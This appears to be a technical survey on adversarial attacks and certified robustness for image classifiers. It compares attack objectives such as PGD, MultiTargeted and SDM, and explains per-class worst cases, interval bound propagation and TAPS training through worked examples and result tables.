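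The training method can affect the gap between two attacks more than the number of classes does. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture with several methods and compared PGD on cross-entropy with their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM). On CIFAR-10, SDM found errors on a further 6.44% of images for a network trained with MART, but only 1.47% for one trained with HAT. Going from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 widened the gap for HAT and TRADES but narrowed it slightly for MART and LOAT.

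The two mixed networks had the largest gaps between accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy was 74.96% under cross-entropy and 68.06% under AutoAttack for the CIFAR-10 network, and 67.55% and 58.31% for the ImageNet network. The mixed ImageNet network appeared to lead the next best by 8 points under cross-entropy, but its lead under AutoAttack was about 1 point.

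### Equal computation for MultiTargeted and PGD

In 2019, Gowal and colleagues controlled for compute by giving PGD and MultiTargeted, which makes one run for each wrong class, the same maximum number of gradient computations. They tuned PGD by searching over optimisers, step sizes and objectives but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted, which if anything favoured PGD.

| Network | Gradients per picture, at most | Tuned PGD (%) | MultiTargeted (%) | All attacks combined (%) |
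|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 1,800,000 | 88.21 | 88.43 | 88.18 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 44.51 | 44.05 | 44.03 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180,000 | 53.70 | 53.07 | 53.05 |

(The combined column also includes an attack that alternates between the logit differences and the margin loss.)

On the two CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted beat tuned PGD by 0.46 and 0.63 points. More restarts didn't eliminate the difference. On one network, MultiTargeted with a single restart per class was stronger than ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts. These differences are smaller than those in the 2026 study, but tuned PGD could use the margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

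On MNIST, ordinary PGD beat MultiTargeted by 0.22 percentage points, or 22 images in 10,000. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network's lack of local linearity, which makes the number of restarts matter more than the objective. With equal computation, PGD has 1,800 restarts for its one objective, while MultiTargeted has only 200 for each class. MultiTargeted worked better on a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, which supports their explanation. Both networks were trained for the same task, so MNIST alone can't explain the reversal.

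The choice of attack also changed a comparison between two defences. Gowal and colleagues tested an ImageNet network with and without added denoising layers, using a per-pixel limit of 16/255. The version with denoising layers appeared more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Both had been trained against attacks with randomly chosen targets, so this result doesn't contradict the denoising network's advantage against such attacks.

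### Newer attacks on one network

Three of the papers attack the same CIFAR-10 network, a WRN-28-10 with 92.44% accuracy on unaltered images, so their results can go in one table, although the starting points and code differ.

| Attack | Gradients per picture, at most | Robust accuracy (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 70.31 | Xie and colleagues |
| PGD, DLR | 100 | 68.31 | Xie and colleagues |
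| PGD, margin loss | 100 | 68.22 | Xie and colleagues |
| PGD, probability margin | 100 | 68.10 | Xie and colleagues |
| PGD, MIFPE (cross-entropy on rescaled logits) | 100 | 67.51 | Xie and colleagues |
| PGD, alternating objectives | 100 | 67.46 | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, refined hybrid | about 100 | 67.44 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |
| Margin decomposition | 100 | 67.42 | Xie and colleagues |
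| BETA | 270 | 67.37 | Robey and colleagues |
| Probability-margin attack | 100 | 67.33 | Xie and colleagues |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 900 | 67.29 | Al-Najjar and Jelasity |

Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowers measured robustness by 2.00 points. The results for DLR, the margin loss and the probability margin differ by only 0.21 points. Rescaling the logits at every step, changing the objective during the run or starting with larger steps lowers measured robustness by more than another half a point. The results for the last seven attacks are within 0.22 points of one another.

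The alternating attack comes from a 2022 paper by Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos. In Xie and colleagues' tests, it beat plain PGD with cross-entropy, DLR, the margin loss or the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. Plain PGD with MIFPE was within 0.2 points of the alternating attack on all but one network. The probability-margin attack, which uses the probability margin in two stages, was stronger than both, and robust accuracy under it was at most 0.37 points higher than under AutoAttack on every network. In a timing test on one ImageNet model, the probability-margin attack took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328. The probability margin helped most on ImageNet, where under plain PGD it beat the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss by an average of 1.31 points.

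Liu and colleagues report larger gains for SDM, which first lowers the true class's probability and then suppresses, one after another, the classes that compete with the leading wrong classes. With 1,000 steps for every attack, SDM produced an average error rate 3.49 points higher than PGD, 3.77 higher than an attack on the margin loss, 2.80 higher than APGD with cross-entropy, and 1.57 higher than APGD with DLR. However, PGD and the margin-loss attack used a single run with a fixed step size, and the comparison at equal steps included no targeted attack.

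SDM, a single attack, also beat AutoAttack by 0.19 to 0.71 points on the CIFAR-10 networks trained with TRADES, MART, HAT and LOAT. Xie and colleagues combined 17 attacks and improved on AutoAttack by no more than 0.18 points on nine of ten leaderboard networks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues tested SDM on networks they had trained themselves.

MOS-Attack, which Guo, Gong and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, optimises several surrogate losses at once. Al-Najjar and Jelasity mention it as a more complex alternative to using losses in sequence, but don't test it against their hybrids.

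### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison gives each objective the same number of gradient evaluations, calculated as steps times restarts times target classes. Equal step counts aren't enough, because 100 steps against each of nine classes can take 900 gradient evaluations. Running time is also useful, but it depends partly on how soon the code stops attacking images that are already misclassified.

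Each objective also needs its own tuning. The public leaderboard for the TRADES network listed 56.53% accuracy after one attack run of 1,000 steps. Gowal and colleagues also used 1,000 gradients, but split them into 20 tuned runs of 50 steps and lowered accuracy to 54.05%. This 2.48-point drop is larger than the gap between cross-entropy and DLR on CIFAR-10 in the 2026 study, although the tuning may have included a change of objective.

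The optimiser can change which attack looks best. Xie and colleagues repeated some tests with the Adam optimiser instead of sign steps. On the network in the last table, measured robustness under the probability-margin attack rose from 67.33% to 71.46%, which made the attack barely stronger than cross-entropy at 71.72%. Under the alternating attack, it rose only from 67.46% to 68.42%. Xie and colleagues write that their loss remained consistently superior with Adam, but these figures contradict that for the full attack. Gowal and colleagues, however, found Adam the most consistent choice with their own settings.

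A lead of 0.1 points in a single run is weak evidence that one objective is better. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's combination of cross-entropy and targeted DLR left 67.31% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 67.29% for targeted DLR alone. A combination can't be weaker than one of its parts, so the targeted runs must have differed. On one CIFAR-100 network, replacing DLR with the stronger hybrid raised robust accuracy under the combined attack from 44.31% to 44.43%, which made the combination slightly weaker. The attacks should therefore run on the same images, preferably several times with different random starts.

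Finally, a comparison should report which pictures each attack breaks. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pictures, attack A breaks 30 that B misses and B breaks 20 that A misses. A is ahead by one percentage point, with a standard error of √50 ≈ 7 pictures, or 0.7 points, and both attacks are worth running. If A instead breaks 10 that B misses and B breaks none that A misses, A is still ahead by one point, but B is redundant.

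Xie and colleagues added other attacks to the probability-margin attack on ten CIFAR-10 networks. Adding PGD on cross-entropy lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 points, while adding APGD on targeted DLR lowered it by up to 0.52 points. The largest drop was on the mixed network, where all 17 attacks together reduced accuracy to 67.07%, 0.99 points below the accuracy under AutoAttack.

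## How do worst cases taken one class at a time relate to true robustness?

A classifier is robust at an input exactly when the maximum of each logit difference over the perturbation set is negative. Finding these maxima exactly, one wrong class at a time, therefore always determines whether an error exists. It doesn't determine the maximum cross-entropy, because the logit differences for different classes usually reach their maxima at different inputs.

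### Swapping the two maxima

The per-class worst case of class i, D_i, is the largest value of d_i over the perturbation set. In the two-pixel example, D_2 is 0.3, reached at u = 1, v = −1, and D_3 is −0.1, reached at u = v = 1.

The classifier errs somewhere in the set exactly when the largest margin loss over the set is zero or more. This loss equals the largest D_i, because the maximum over inputs and the maximum over classes can be taken in either order. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when every D_i is negative.

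*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any continuous classifier on a closed box of inputs. Continuity and the closed box ensure that some input reaches each D_i. Without them, a logit difference could approach zero without reaching it, and the limiting value of zero would wrongly suggest an error.

The equivalence doesn't make robustness easier to decide. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) states the verification problem as a single optimisation over inputs and classes, which is NP-hard. Splitting it by class gives K − 1 problems that can each be hard. The split is still useful because a proof that D_2 is negative rules out class 2, so the remaining effort can go to the other classes.

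### The worst-case corner

We can use the per-class worst cases as the coordinates of a single point, the worst-case corner. This point is a corner of the smallest box around the reachable set. The box spans each logit difference from its lowest to its highest value.

In the triangle with corners A = (−0.1, −0.1), B = (0.3, −2) and C = (−2, 0.3), both logit differences range from −2 to 0.3, so the worst-case corner is (0.3, 0.3). Those logit differences would give a misclassification, and the triangle does contain errors, at B and C. No input produces the worst-case corner, however, because d_2 reaches 0.3 only at B, where d_3 is −2.

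The box adds many outputs that the network never produces, but it never raises a false alarm, because the region of correct outputs limits each coordinate separately, requiring d_2 < 0 and d_3 < 0. If the smallest box crosses the limit for d_2, some real output crosses it too, since otherwise the box could be smaller. Mao and colleagues make the same observation in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, where they combine the worst cases into one point and note that, if this point is computed exactly, classifying it correctly corresponds to true robustness.

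The loss at the corner is less reliable. At (0.3, 0.3) the cross-entropy is ln(1 + 2e^0.3) = 1.308, while the highest cross-entropy in the triangle is 1.033, at the correctly classified point A. Cross-entropy rises with every logit difference, so the loss at the corner can't be lower than the true maximum, but it can be much higher.

| Reachable set | Worst-case corner | Corner classified | Loss at the corner | Highest reachable cross-entropy | Robust? |
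|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pixel example | (0.3, −0.1) | wrongly | 1.180 | 1.033 | no |
| Triangle | (0.3, 0.3) | wrongly | 1.308 | 1.033 | no |
| Triangle with 0.35 subtracted from both differences | (−0.05, −0.05) | correctly | 1.066 | 0.822 | yes |

In the last row the classifier is robust, although the loss at its corner is higher than any cross-entropy that the two non-robust classifiers can produce. The signs of the D_i determine robustness. The loss at an exact corner is enough to determine it only if that loss is below ln 2, in which case every D_i must be negative, or is ln K or above, in which case at least one D_i must be zero or more.

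### How far the corner's loss can overshoot

Let m be the largest per-class worst case. Some input reaches it, and the cross-entropy there is at least ln(1 + e^m), since the other wrong classes can only add to the sum. At the corner, none of the K − 1 terms exceeds e^m. Together these give

ln(1 + e^m) ≤ true worst-case cross-entropy ≤ loss at the corner ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^m)

With two classes, all four quantities are equal. With K > 2 classes, the two outer expressions differ by less than ln(K − 1), so the corner's loss can't exceed the true maximum by more than that.

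The overstatement can come close to this limit. Suppose the reachable set consists of K − 1 outputs and all their weighted averages, where each of these outputs has a logit difference of 0.3 for a different wrong class and −20 for the other wrong classes. Cross-entropy is convex, so its maximum over the set is at one of the original outputs, where only one term contributes noticeably, whereas all K − 1 terms do at the worst-case corner.

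| Classes K | Highest reachable cross-entropy | Loss at the corner | Overstatement | Limit ln(K − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.854 | 1.308 | 0.454 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 2.576 | 1.722 | 2.197 |
| 100 | 0.854 | 4.903 | 4.048 | 4.595 |
| 1,000 | 0.854 | 7.207 | 6.353 | 6.907 |

Real networks probably lie in between, because an input that raises one wrong class often raises similar classes too. If a single input reaches every D_i, the overstatement is zero.

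This matters for certified training, which usually minimises the loss at a corner or at an upper bound on it. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) lists two conditions under which the loss at such a point is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The loss must depend only on the logit differences, and it must increase whenever a wrong class's difference increases. Cross-entropy satisfies both. The margin loss increases only when the largest difference does, but the bound still holds. At the corner, the bound is exact for the margin loss, because the loss there and its true maximum both equal m.

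In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) bound the cross-entropy as a whole instead of bounding each class separately, which they call loss fusion. They report that it made training about a hundred times more efficient and let them use linear bounds on Tiny ImageNet and a downscaled ImageNet, where earlier versions of the method needed too much computation because of the number of classes. But a tighter bound on the cross-entropy isn't always better for deciding robustness. In the triangle, the best possible bound is 1.033, which lies in the band where cross-entropy doesn't determine robustness, while the coordinates of the corner give the right answer.

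### Why raw logits are not enough

The equivalence holds for logit differences but fails if we put the box around the logits themselves. Suppose there are two classes, the true logit z_1 ranges from 1 to 3 over the perturbation set, and z_2 always equals z_1 − 1. The logit difference z_2 − z_1 is −1 everywhere, so the classifier is robust.

The logit z_2 ranges from 0 to 2, so the smallest box around the logits includes the point where z_1 is 1 and z_2 is 2. At that point, class 2 wins by 1. No input produces logits near this point, because z_2 is 2 only when z_1 is 3. The error is therefore spurious, even though both ranges are exact.

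In a plot of the raw logits, the border between correct and wrong outputs is the diagonal z_2 = z_1. The smallest axis-aligned box around a set of outputs can cross this diagonal even when the set doesn't. Subtracting z_1 from both logits turns the border into the line d_2 = 0, where d_2 = z_2 - z_1. This line is parallel to the sides of a box drawn in the new coordinates, so the smallest box crosses it only if the set does.

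The false alarm can be arbitrarily large. If z_1 ranges from 1 to 101 and z_2 is still always 1 lower, the raw box includes a point where class 2 wins by 99. Adding the same function of the pixels to every logit can widen the ranges this way without changing any prediction.

The raw-logit estimate is nevertheless a valid upper bound. For every wrong class i,

D_i ≤ (highest z_i) − (lowest z_y)

because no difference between the two logits can exceed the gap between their extremes. If the right-hand side is negative for every wrong class, the classifier is robust. If it isn't, nothing follows.

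### Interval bound propagation on a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes upper bounds on the D_i cheaply. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe the procedure and put its cost at about two ordinary passes through the network. It starts with an interval for each pixel and carries the intervals through one layer at a time:

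- For a linear layer, write each interval as a centre and a radius. Apply the layer to the centres as usual. To get the new radii, multiply the old ones by the absolute values of the weights.
- For a rectified linear unit (ReLU), or any other function that never decreases, apply the function to both ends of the interval.

Take a network with two pixels u and v, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

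h_1 = ReLU(u + v) and h_2 = ReLU(u − v)

There are three classes, of which class 1 is the true one, with logits

z_1 = 3 + h_1 + h_2, z_2 = 0.5 + 2h_1, z_3 = 2h_1 + 2h_2

On the unaltered picture, u = v = 0, both hidden units are 0 and the logits are 3, 0.5 and 0.

1. The pixels have centre 0 and radius 1.
2. The sums u + v and u − v have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so each lies between −2 and 2.
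3. After the ReLU, h_1 and h_2 each lie between 0 and 2.
4. The last layer gives z_1 between 3 and 7, z_2 between 0.5 and 4.5, and z_3 between 0 and 8.

Subtracting the lowest z_1 from the highest value of each wrong logit gives upper bounds of 1.5 for d_2 and 5 for d_3. Both are positive, so this version of IBP can't rule out either wrong class.

Gowal and colleagues improve the bounds by merging the last layer with the subtraction. Here this means working out the logit differences as functions of the hidden units before applying any intervals:

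d_2 = −2.5 + h_1 − h_2 and d_3 = −3 + h_1 + h_2

With h_1 and h_2 between 0 and 2, d_2 is at most −0.5 and d_3 at most 1. The merged version therefore proves that class 2 can never win, but it does not rule out class 3. The subtraction has to be merged into the weights. If it were a separate layer after the logits, IBP would first bound each logit separately, and the bounds would again be 1.5 and 5.

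Class 3 can't win either. Its bound of 1 assumes that h_1 and h_2 are both 2, which would require both u + v = 2 and u − v = 2, and so u = 2. IBP doesn't account for both units depending on the same pixels. h_1 + h_2 never exceeds 2, so the true worst case of d_3 is −1.

| Method | Bound on d_2 | Bound on d_3 | Cross-entropy at these values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst cases | −0.5 | −1 | 0.680 |
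| IBP with the last layer merged | −0.5 | 1 | 1.464 |
| Smallest box around the raw logits | 1.5 | 1 | 2.104 |
| IBP on the raw logits | 1.5 | 5 | 5.036 |

In this network the input u = v = 1 reaches both exact worst cases, so 0.680 is also the true worst-case cross-entropy. Training with IBP on the raw logits would use a loss more than seven times as high for this picture, even though the picture is robust.

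Splitting the perturbation set into pieces can recover the lost information. If we divide the square into three horizontal strips, each covering a range of length 2/3 in v, IBP shows that d_3 is at most −1/3 and d_2 is at most −0.5 in every strip. These bounds are all negative, which proves the picture robust. De Palma and colleagues describe the general method, called branch and bound, which keeps splitting until every piece is either proved safe or found to contain an error. For large images, verifiers usually split a ReLU into its two linear parts instead of splitting the pixel ranges.

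### The smallest box and the layer-by-layer box

IBP puts a new box around the outputs of every layer, and each box includes points that the network can't produce. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with a square that is rotated by 45 degrees at each layer. An upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide as the square, and the next layer rotates that larger box. After eight layers the square is back where it started, but the layer-by-layer box is 16 times as wide.

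Optimisation can give tighter bounds by accounting for the dependencies between units (*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, 2026), but each bound then requires solving a separate problem.

The 2023 paper by Mao, Müller and colleagues works out when the two boxes coincide, starting with two-layer linear networks. To find the widths of the smallest box, one multiplies the two weight matrices and then takes absolute values. For the layer-by-layer box, one takes the absolute values before multiplying. The two boxes coincide for every input box exactly when no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. A path's sign is the sign of the product of its weights.

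This condition fails in the small network once we remove its ReLUs. The pixel v then reaches d_3 through h_1 with weight 1 and through h_2 with weight −1. These contributions cancel, leaving d_3 = −3 + 2u, which is at most −1. The layer-by-layer calculation instead adds the absolute values of the contributions and gives a bound of 1.

Networks without negative weights satisfy the condition. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) notes that IBP evaluates each layer of such a network at the two ends of its input interval. This helps less with logit differences, because subtracting the true class's weights from those of a wrong class can produce negative weights.

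Mao, Müller and colleagues define tightness as the width of the smallest box divided by that of the layer-by-layer box, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden units, they calculate a tightness of about 0.056, so the layer-by-layer box is about 18 times too wide, and the tightness falls exponentially with depth. They also measured tightness in trained CIFAR-10 networks, from how fast each box grows around an input when the perturbation is very small.

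| Training method | Limit per pixel | Tightness | Accuracy on unaltered pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 |

(SABR, a certified training method, propagates only a small box around an attacked input.)

For a network trained with PGD, IBP gives a box hundreds of times too wide, so it can prove almost nothing, however robust the network is. Training on IBP bounds makes the bounds nearly exact but considerably lowers the network's ordinary accuracy. Proofs don't always need such tight boxes, because a more precise verifier can make up for some of the looseness. At 2/255, such a verifier proved 57.7% of images robust for the network trained with SABR and 51.3% for the one trained with IBP.

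### Exact values, overestimates and underestimates

In practice, the per-class worst cases of a large network are almost always estimates, and what they prove depends on whether they are too high or too low. IBP and other sound bounds are never below the true D_i, so a loose bound can make a proof fail but can't make it wrong. *TorchLean* (2026) describes software that applies the same rule when checking such proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Its checker accepts a bound looser than the one it computes, and rejects a tighter one unless it can prove that the tighter bound holds.

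An attack that maximises each logit difference separately never finds values above the true maximum D_i, so it can prove an error but not robustness. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues showed a handwritten eight that a small network classified correctly after PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

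Underestimates can also reverse the order of the losses. In the triangle, a perfect attack on each class gives (0.3, 0.3) and a loss of 1.308, above the true worst-case cross-entropy of 1.033. A poor attack that reached only −1 for each class would give a loss of 0.551, below the true value.

| Per-class values | All are negative | At least one is zero or more | Cross-entropy computed from them |
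|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | robust | not robust | at least the true worst case |
| Overestimates, as from IBP | robust | undecided | at least the true worst case, and at least the loss at the exact corner |
| Underestimates, as from attacks | undecided | not robust, and the attacked input proves it | at most the loss at the exact corner, but above or below the true worst case |

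## How are multi-sample attack estimators built and evaluated?

IBP tends to overestimate the worst case for each class, while attacks tend to underestimate it. In *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, Mao and colleagues introduced TAPS, a certified training method that uses IBP for the first layers of a network and attacks for the rest, so that the two errors partly cancel. TAPS runs a separate attack for each wrong class and combines the results in one loss, a procedure they call multi-estimator PGD.

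### From a perturbation set to a loss

TAPS computes its loss for a training picture in four steps:

1. Split the network into a front part and a back part.
2. Push the perturbation set through the front part with IBP. This gives an interval for every intermediate value, and together the intervals form a box.
3. For each wrong class i, run PGD inside the box to find intermediate values that make d_i as large as possible. Only the back part of the network has to run.
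4. Insert the largest d_i found for each class into the cross-entropy formula.

MultiTargeted and TAPS both maximise one logit difference at a time. MultiTargeted changes pixels and can stop at the first error, whereas TAPS changes intermediate values and needs a result for every class.

The small network from the discussion of IBP shows how this works if we add a second hidden layer. The pixels u and v again run from −1 to 1. The front part computes

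h_1 = ReLU(u + v) and h_2 = ReLU(u − v)

and the back part computes

g_1 = ReLU(h_1 − h_2), g_2 = ReLU(h_2 − h_1), g_3 = ReLU(h_1 + h_2)

d_2 = −2.5 + g_1 + g_2 and d_3 = −3 + g_3

IBP bounds both h_1 and h_2 between 0 and 2. Inside this box, the attack on class 2 moves one of them to 2 and the other to 0, where d_2 is −0.5. The attack on class 3 moves both to 2, where d_3 is 1. The TAPS loss is therefore ln(1 + e^(−0.5) + e^1) = 1.464.

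Continuing with IBP through the back part would give a higher loss of 2.104, from a bound of 1.5 on d_2. IBP adds the maximum values of g_1 and g_2, which are 2 each, although at least one of g_1 and g_2 is always zero. This overestimate doesn't arise with PGD, because it evaluates the back part at actual values of h_1 and h_2.

### One attacked point or one for each class

TAPS could instead run a single attack on cross-entropy inside the box. The two versions differ in where the maximum stands:

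single-estimator loss = max over the box of ln(1 + the sum of exp(d_i))

multi-sample loss = ln(1 + the sum of exp(max over the box of d_i))

In the single-estimator loss, all the logit differences come from the same point. The multi-sample loss moves the maximum inside the sum, so each difference comes from the point in the box that is worst for that class. If the attacks are exact, the multi-sample loss is therefore at least as large as the single-estimator loss.

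| Estimate in the example | d_2 | d_3 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst cases | −0.5 | −1 | 0.680 |
| One attack on cross-entropy inside the box | −2.5 | 1 | 1.335 |
| TAPS, one attack for each class | −0.5 | 1 | 1.464 |
| IBP through the whole network | 1.5 | 1 | 2.104 |

The single attack goes to h_1 = h_2 = 2, which is the worst case for class 3 but harmless for class 2. The logit difference of class 2 then has a weight of only 0.02 in the gradient that trains the network. With separate attacks, its weight is 0.14, and the gradient comes from the point most favorable to class 2. Separate attacks therefore let every wrong class contribute to each training step, even if another class dominates at the point of highest cross-entropy.

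Combining the classes adds nothing to testing. A tester who attacks the pixels only needs to know whether any attack produced a wrong label, and that can't be determined from a combined loss between ln 2 and ln K.

### Errors in both directions

The box in TAPS contains combinations of intermediate values that no allowed input produces, which pushes the estimate up. The attacks inside the box may also miss the highest point, which pushes the estimate down, so it can be too high or too low overall.

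In the example, the box has the larger effect because the attack on class 3 uses h_1 = h_2 = 2, which no allowed input produces. The true worst case of d_3 is −1, so the classifier is robust and the error found by the attack is spurious. If the attack on class 3 had stopped early at h_1 = h_2 = 0.8, d_3 would have been −1.4 and the loss 0.617, below the true worst-case loss of 0.680.

A wrong label found inside the box therefore doesn't prove that the network misclassifies any picture, because the intermediate values that produce it may not correspond to one. An attack that changes a picture's pixels, by contrast, produces an altered picture that anyone can run through the classifier. Failing to find an error inside the box doesn't prove robustness either, since the attack may have missed one. TAPS can train with such an estimate because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

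SABR can also overestimate or underestimate the worst case. It searches for an adversarial input at most ε − τ from the original, then applies IBP to the box of all inputs within τ of the one it found. This smaller box lies entirely inside the perturbation set. IBP overestimates the worst case within the box, but the worst inputs may lie outside it.

Mao and colleagues combine SABR and TAPS in STAPS, which sends SABR's small box through the front part of the network and then attacks each class in the back part. They argue that SABR constrains the early layers too little and the later ones too much, because even small boxes grow from layer to layer. TAPS loosens the constraint only in the later layers, so combining the two should spread it more evenly.

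### Training the front part through an attack

The weights of the front part affect the TAPS loss only by moving the ends of the box. Training these weights with backpropagation therefore requires the derivative of the attacked point with respect to each end. The actual derivative is often zero. For example, if PGD stops at 0.4 in an interval from 0 to 2, moving the lower end slightly leaves the point at 0.4, and the front part gets no gradient.

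Mao and colleagues therefore assign a gradient by a rule, which they call the gradient connector. If an attacked value z lies in an interval from low to high, the lower end receives this share of the gradient with respect to z:

share for the lower end = max(0, 1 − (z − low) / (c × (high − low)))

The upper end's share follows the same formula, measured from the other end. The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the influence of each end reaches. Take the interval from 0 to 2 again:

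| Attacked value z | c = 0: lower, upper | c = 0.5: lower, upper | c = 1: lower, upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0.4 | 0, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.6 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

Suppose z is 0.4 and the loss has a slope of −0.5 there, so the loss rises as z falls. With c = 0.5, the lower end receives a slope of 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. The next training step tends to raise the lower end, which shrinks the box on the side the attack was exploiting.

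With c = 0, only values exactly at an end pass on any gradient, so most of the gradient is lost. With c = 1, a value close to one end also influences the opposite end, which makes little sense. Mao and colleagues use c = 0.5, the largest value at which no point affects both ends. In their tests, this gave the best fit to the training objective, measured by how often the back part classified all the attacked intermediate values correctly. With c = 0, both this measure and ordinary accuracy were poor.

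The rule also assumes that the ends of one interval don't affect the attacked value in another. Apart from the random start, this assumption holds exactly for a single sign step, because the step and the clipping treat each coordinate separately. It is only approximate after several steps, because moving one coordinate can change the gradient for the others.

COLT, an earlier method by Balunović and Vechev, also attacked intermediate values but had no such connection, and the front part of the network never learned to produce small boxes. COLT had to train the network in stages, and training a four-layer network took almost two days.

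A network can have a low TAPS loss and still be too hard to verify, so TAPS training minimizes the TAPS loss multiplied by the ordinary IBP loss. The product is meant to make every picture provable with either the TAPS estimates or IBP bounds. However, the code multiplies batch averages, so it imposes this on the batch and not on each picture. By default, Mao and colleagues also give the TAPS gradient five times the weight, relative to the IBP gradient, that it would get from the product rule.

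### Comparison with the exact worst-case loss

To measure the estimation errors, Mao and colleagues used a network small enough for the exact mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues. They computed the true maximum of the margin loss for every MNIST test image and compared it with the estimates from IBP, SABR, TAPS, and ordinary PGD with 50 steps and three restarts.

IBP always overestimated the loss. SABR's mean error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a thirtieth of IBP's. TAPS also had the smallest mean absolute error and the smallest variance, so its low mean error was not merely due to errors on different images cancelling out. The main comparison used a network trained with TAPS, which might favour TAPS, but Mao and colleagues report the same pattern for networks trained in other ways.

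TAPS trains with cross-entropy, but the comparison uses the margin loss, which doesn't change when exact per-class worst cases are combined. The histograms therefore measure how well the errors of the box and the attacks cancel, but not how much cross-entropy rises when worst cases from different points enter the same sum. With ten classes, this increase can be as large as ln 9 ≈ 2.197, but the comparison doesn't show how large it usually is.

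TAPS also estimates robust accuracy with little compute, as the share of pictures for which the back part withstands all the attacks inside the box. Across all the networks that Mao and colleagues trained, the estimate's correlation with certified accuracy was 0.914 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. On average, it was 1.2 percentage points above certified accuracy on MNIST and 0.3 above on CIFAR-10. Compared with accuracy under attack, it was 0.3 points higher on MNIST and 0.4 lower on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues used it to choose between models and to decide when to stop training, instead of running a verifier each time.

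### How much do the separate attacks contribute?

Mao and colleagues compared one attack on cross-entropy with one attack per class on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They split the network at different points, so that the back part contained one, three or all six ReLU layers.

| ReLU layers in the back part | Certified accuracy (%), one attack | Certified accuracy (%), one attack per class | Ordinary accuracy (%), one attack | Ordinary accuracy (%), one attack per class |
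|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | training collapsed | 93.62 | 31.47 | 97.94 |
| 3 | 92.91 | 93.03 | 98.56 | 98.63 |
| 6 | 92.41 | 92.70 | 98.88 | 98.88 |

Where both versions trained properly, the separate attacks raised certified accuracy by 0.12 and 0.29 percentage points (12 and 29 pictures in 10,000). At both of these splits, TAPS had higher ordinary accuracy than plain IBP training in the same set-up, by at least a point over IBP's 97.60%, but its certified accuracy was below IBP's 93.15%. TAPS certified the most pictures with one ReLU layer in the back part, the split at which the single attack failed completely. The best evidence for the multi-sample loss is therefore that it keeps training stable at a useful split, while the evidence that it otherwise improves accuracy is weak.

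The paper doesn't explain the collapse, but it may happen because a single attack leaves many ends of the box without a gradient. In the example, the single attack ends with h_1 and h_2 both at 2, so with c = 0.5 only the upper ends receive a gradient. The separate attack on class 2 can end with h_2 at 0, which also trains the lower end of h_2's interval. With nine attacks, most intervals probably receive gradients at both ends.

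Separate attacks on ten classes also take nine times as many PGD runs, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. More computation alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, because attack strength has little effect on certified accuracy in TAPS. With one restart, certified accuracy on the same task was 93.36% after one step, 93.15% after 5, 93.62% after 20 and 93.46% after 100. With three restarts, it stayed between 93.47% and 93.55%. These differences show no steady trend, and their range of 0.47 points is larger than either gain in the table.

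The IBP factor in the objective has a much larger effect on certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues varied the weight of the TAPS gradient on the same task:

| Training objective | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP loss alone | 97.6 | 93.37 | 93.15 | 2.3 |
| Product, TAPS weight 5 | 97.94 | 94.01 | 93.62 | 6.9 |
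| Product, TAPS weight 15 | 98.53 | 95.00 | 91.55 | 42.8 |
| TAPS loss alone | 98.5 | 94.50 | 17.50 | 817.1 |

(The last two rows cover only the pictures that the verifier could process in two days.)

Without the IBP factor, the network withstood attacks on 94.50% of the pictures, but the verifier proved only 17.50% robust. For the remaining 77%, it found neither an attack nor a proof. An accurate multi-sample estimate can therefore still produce a network that the verifier cannot certify on most pictures.

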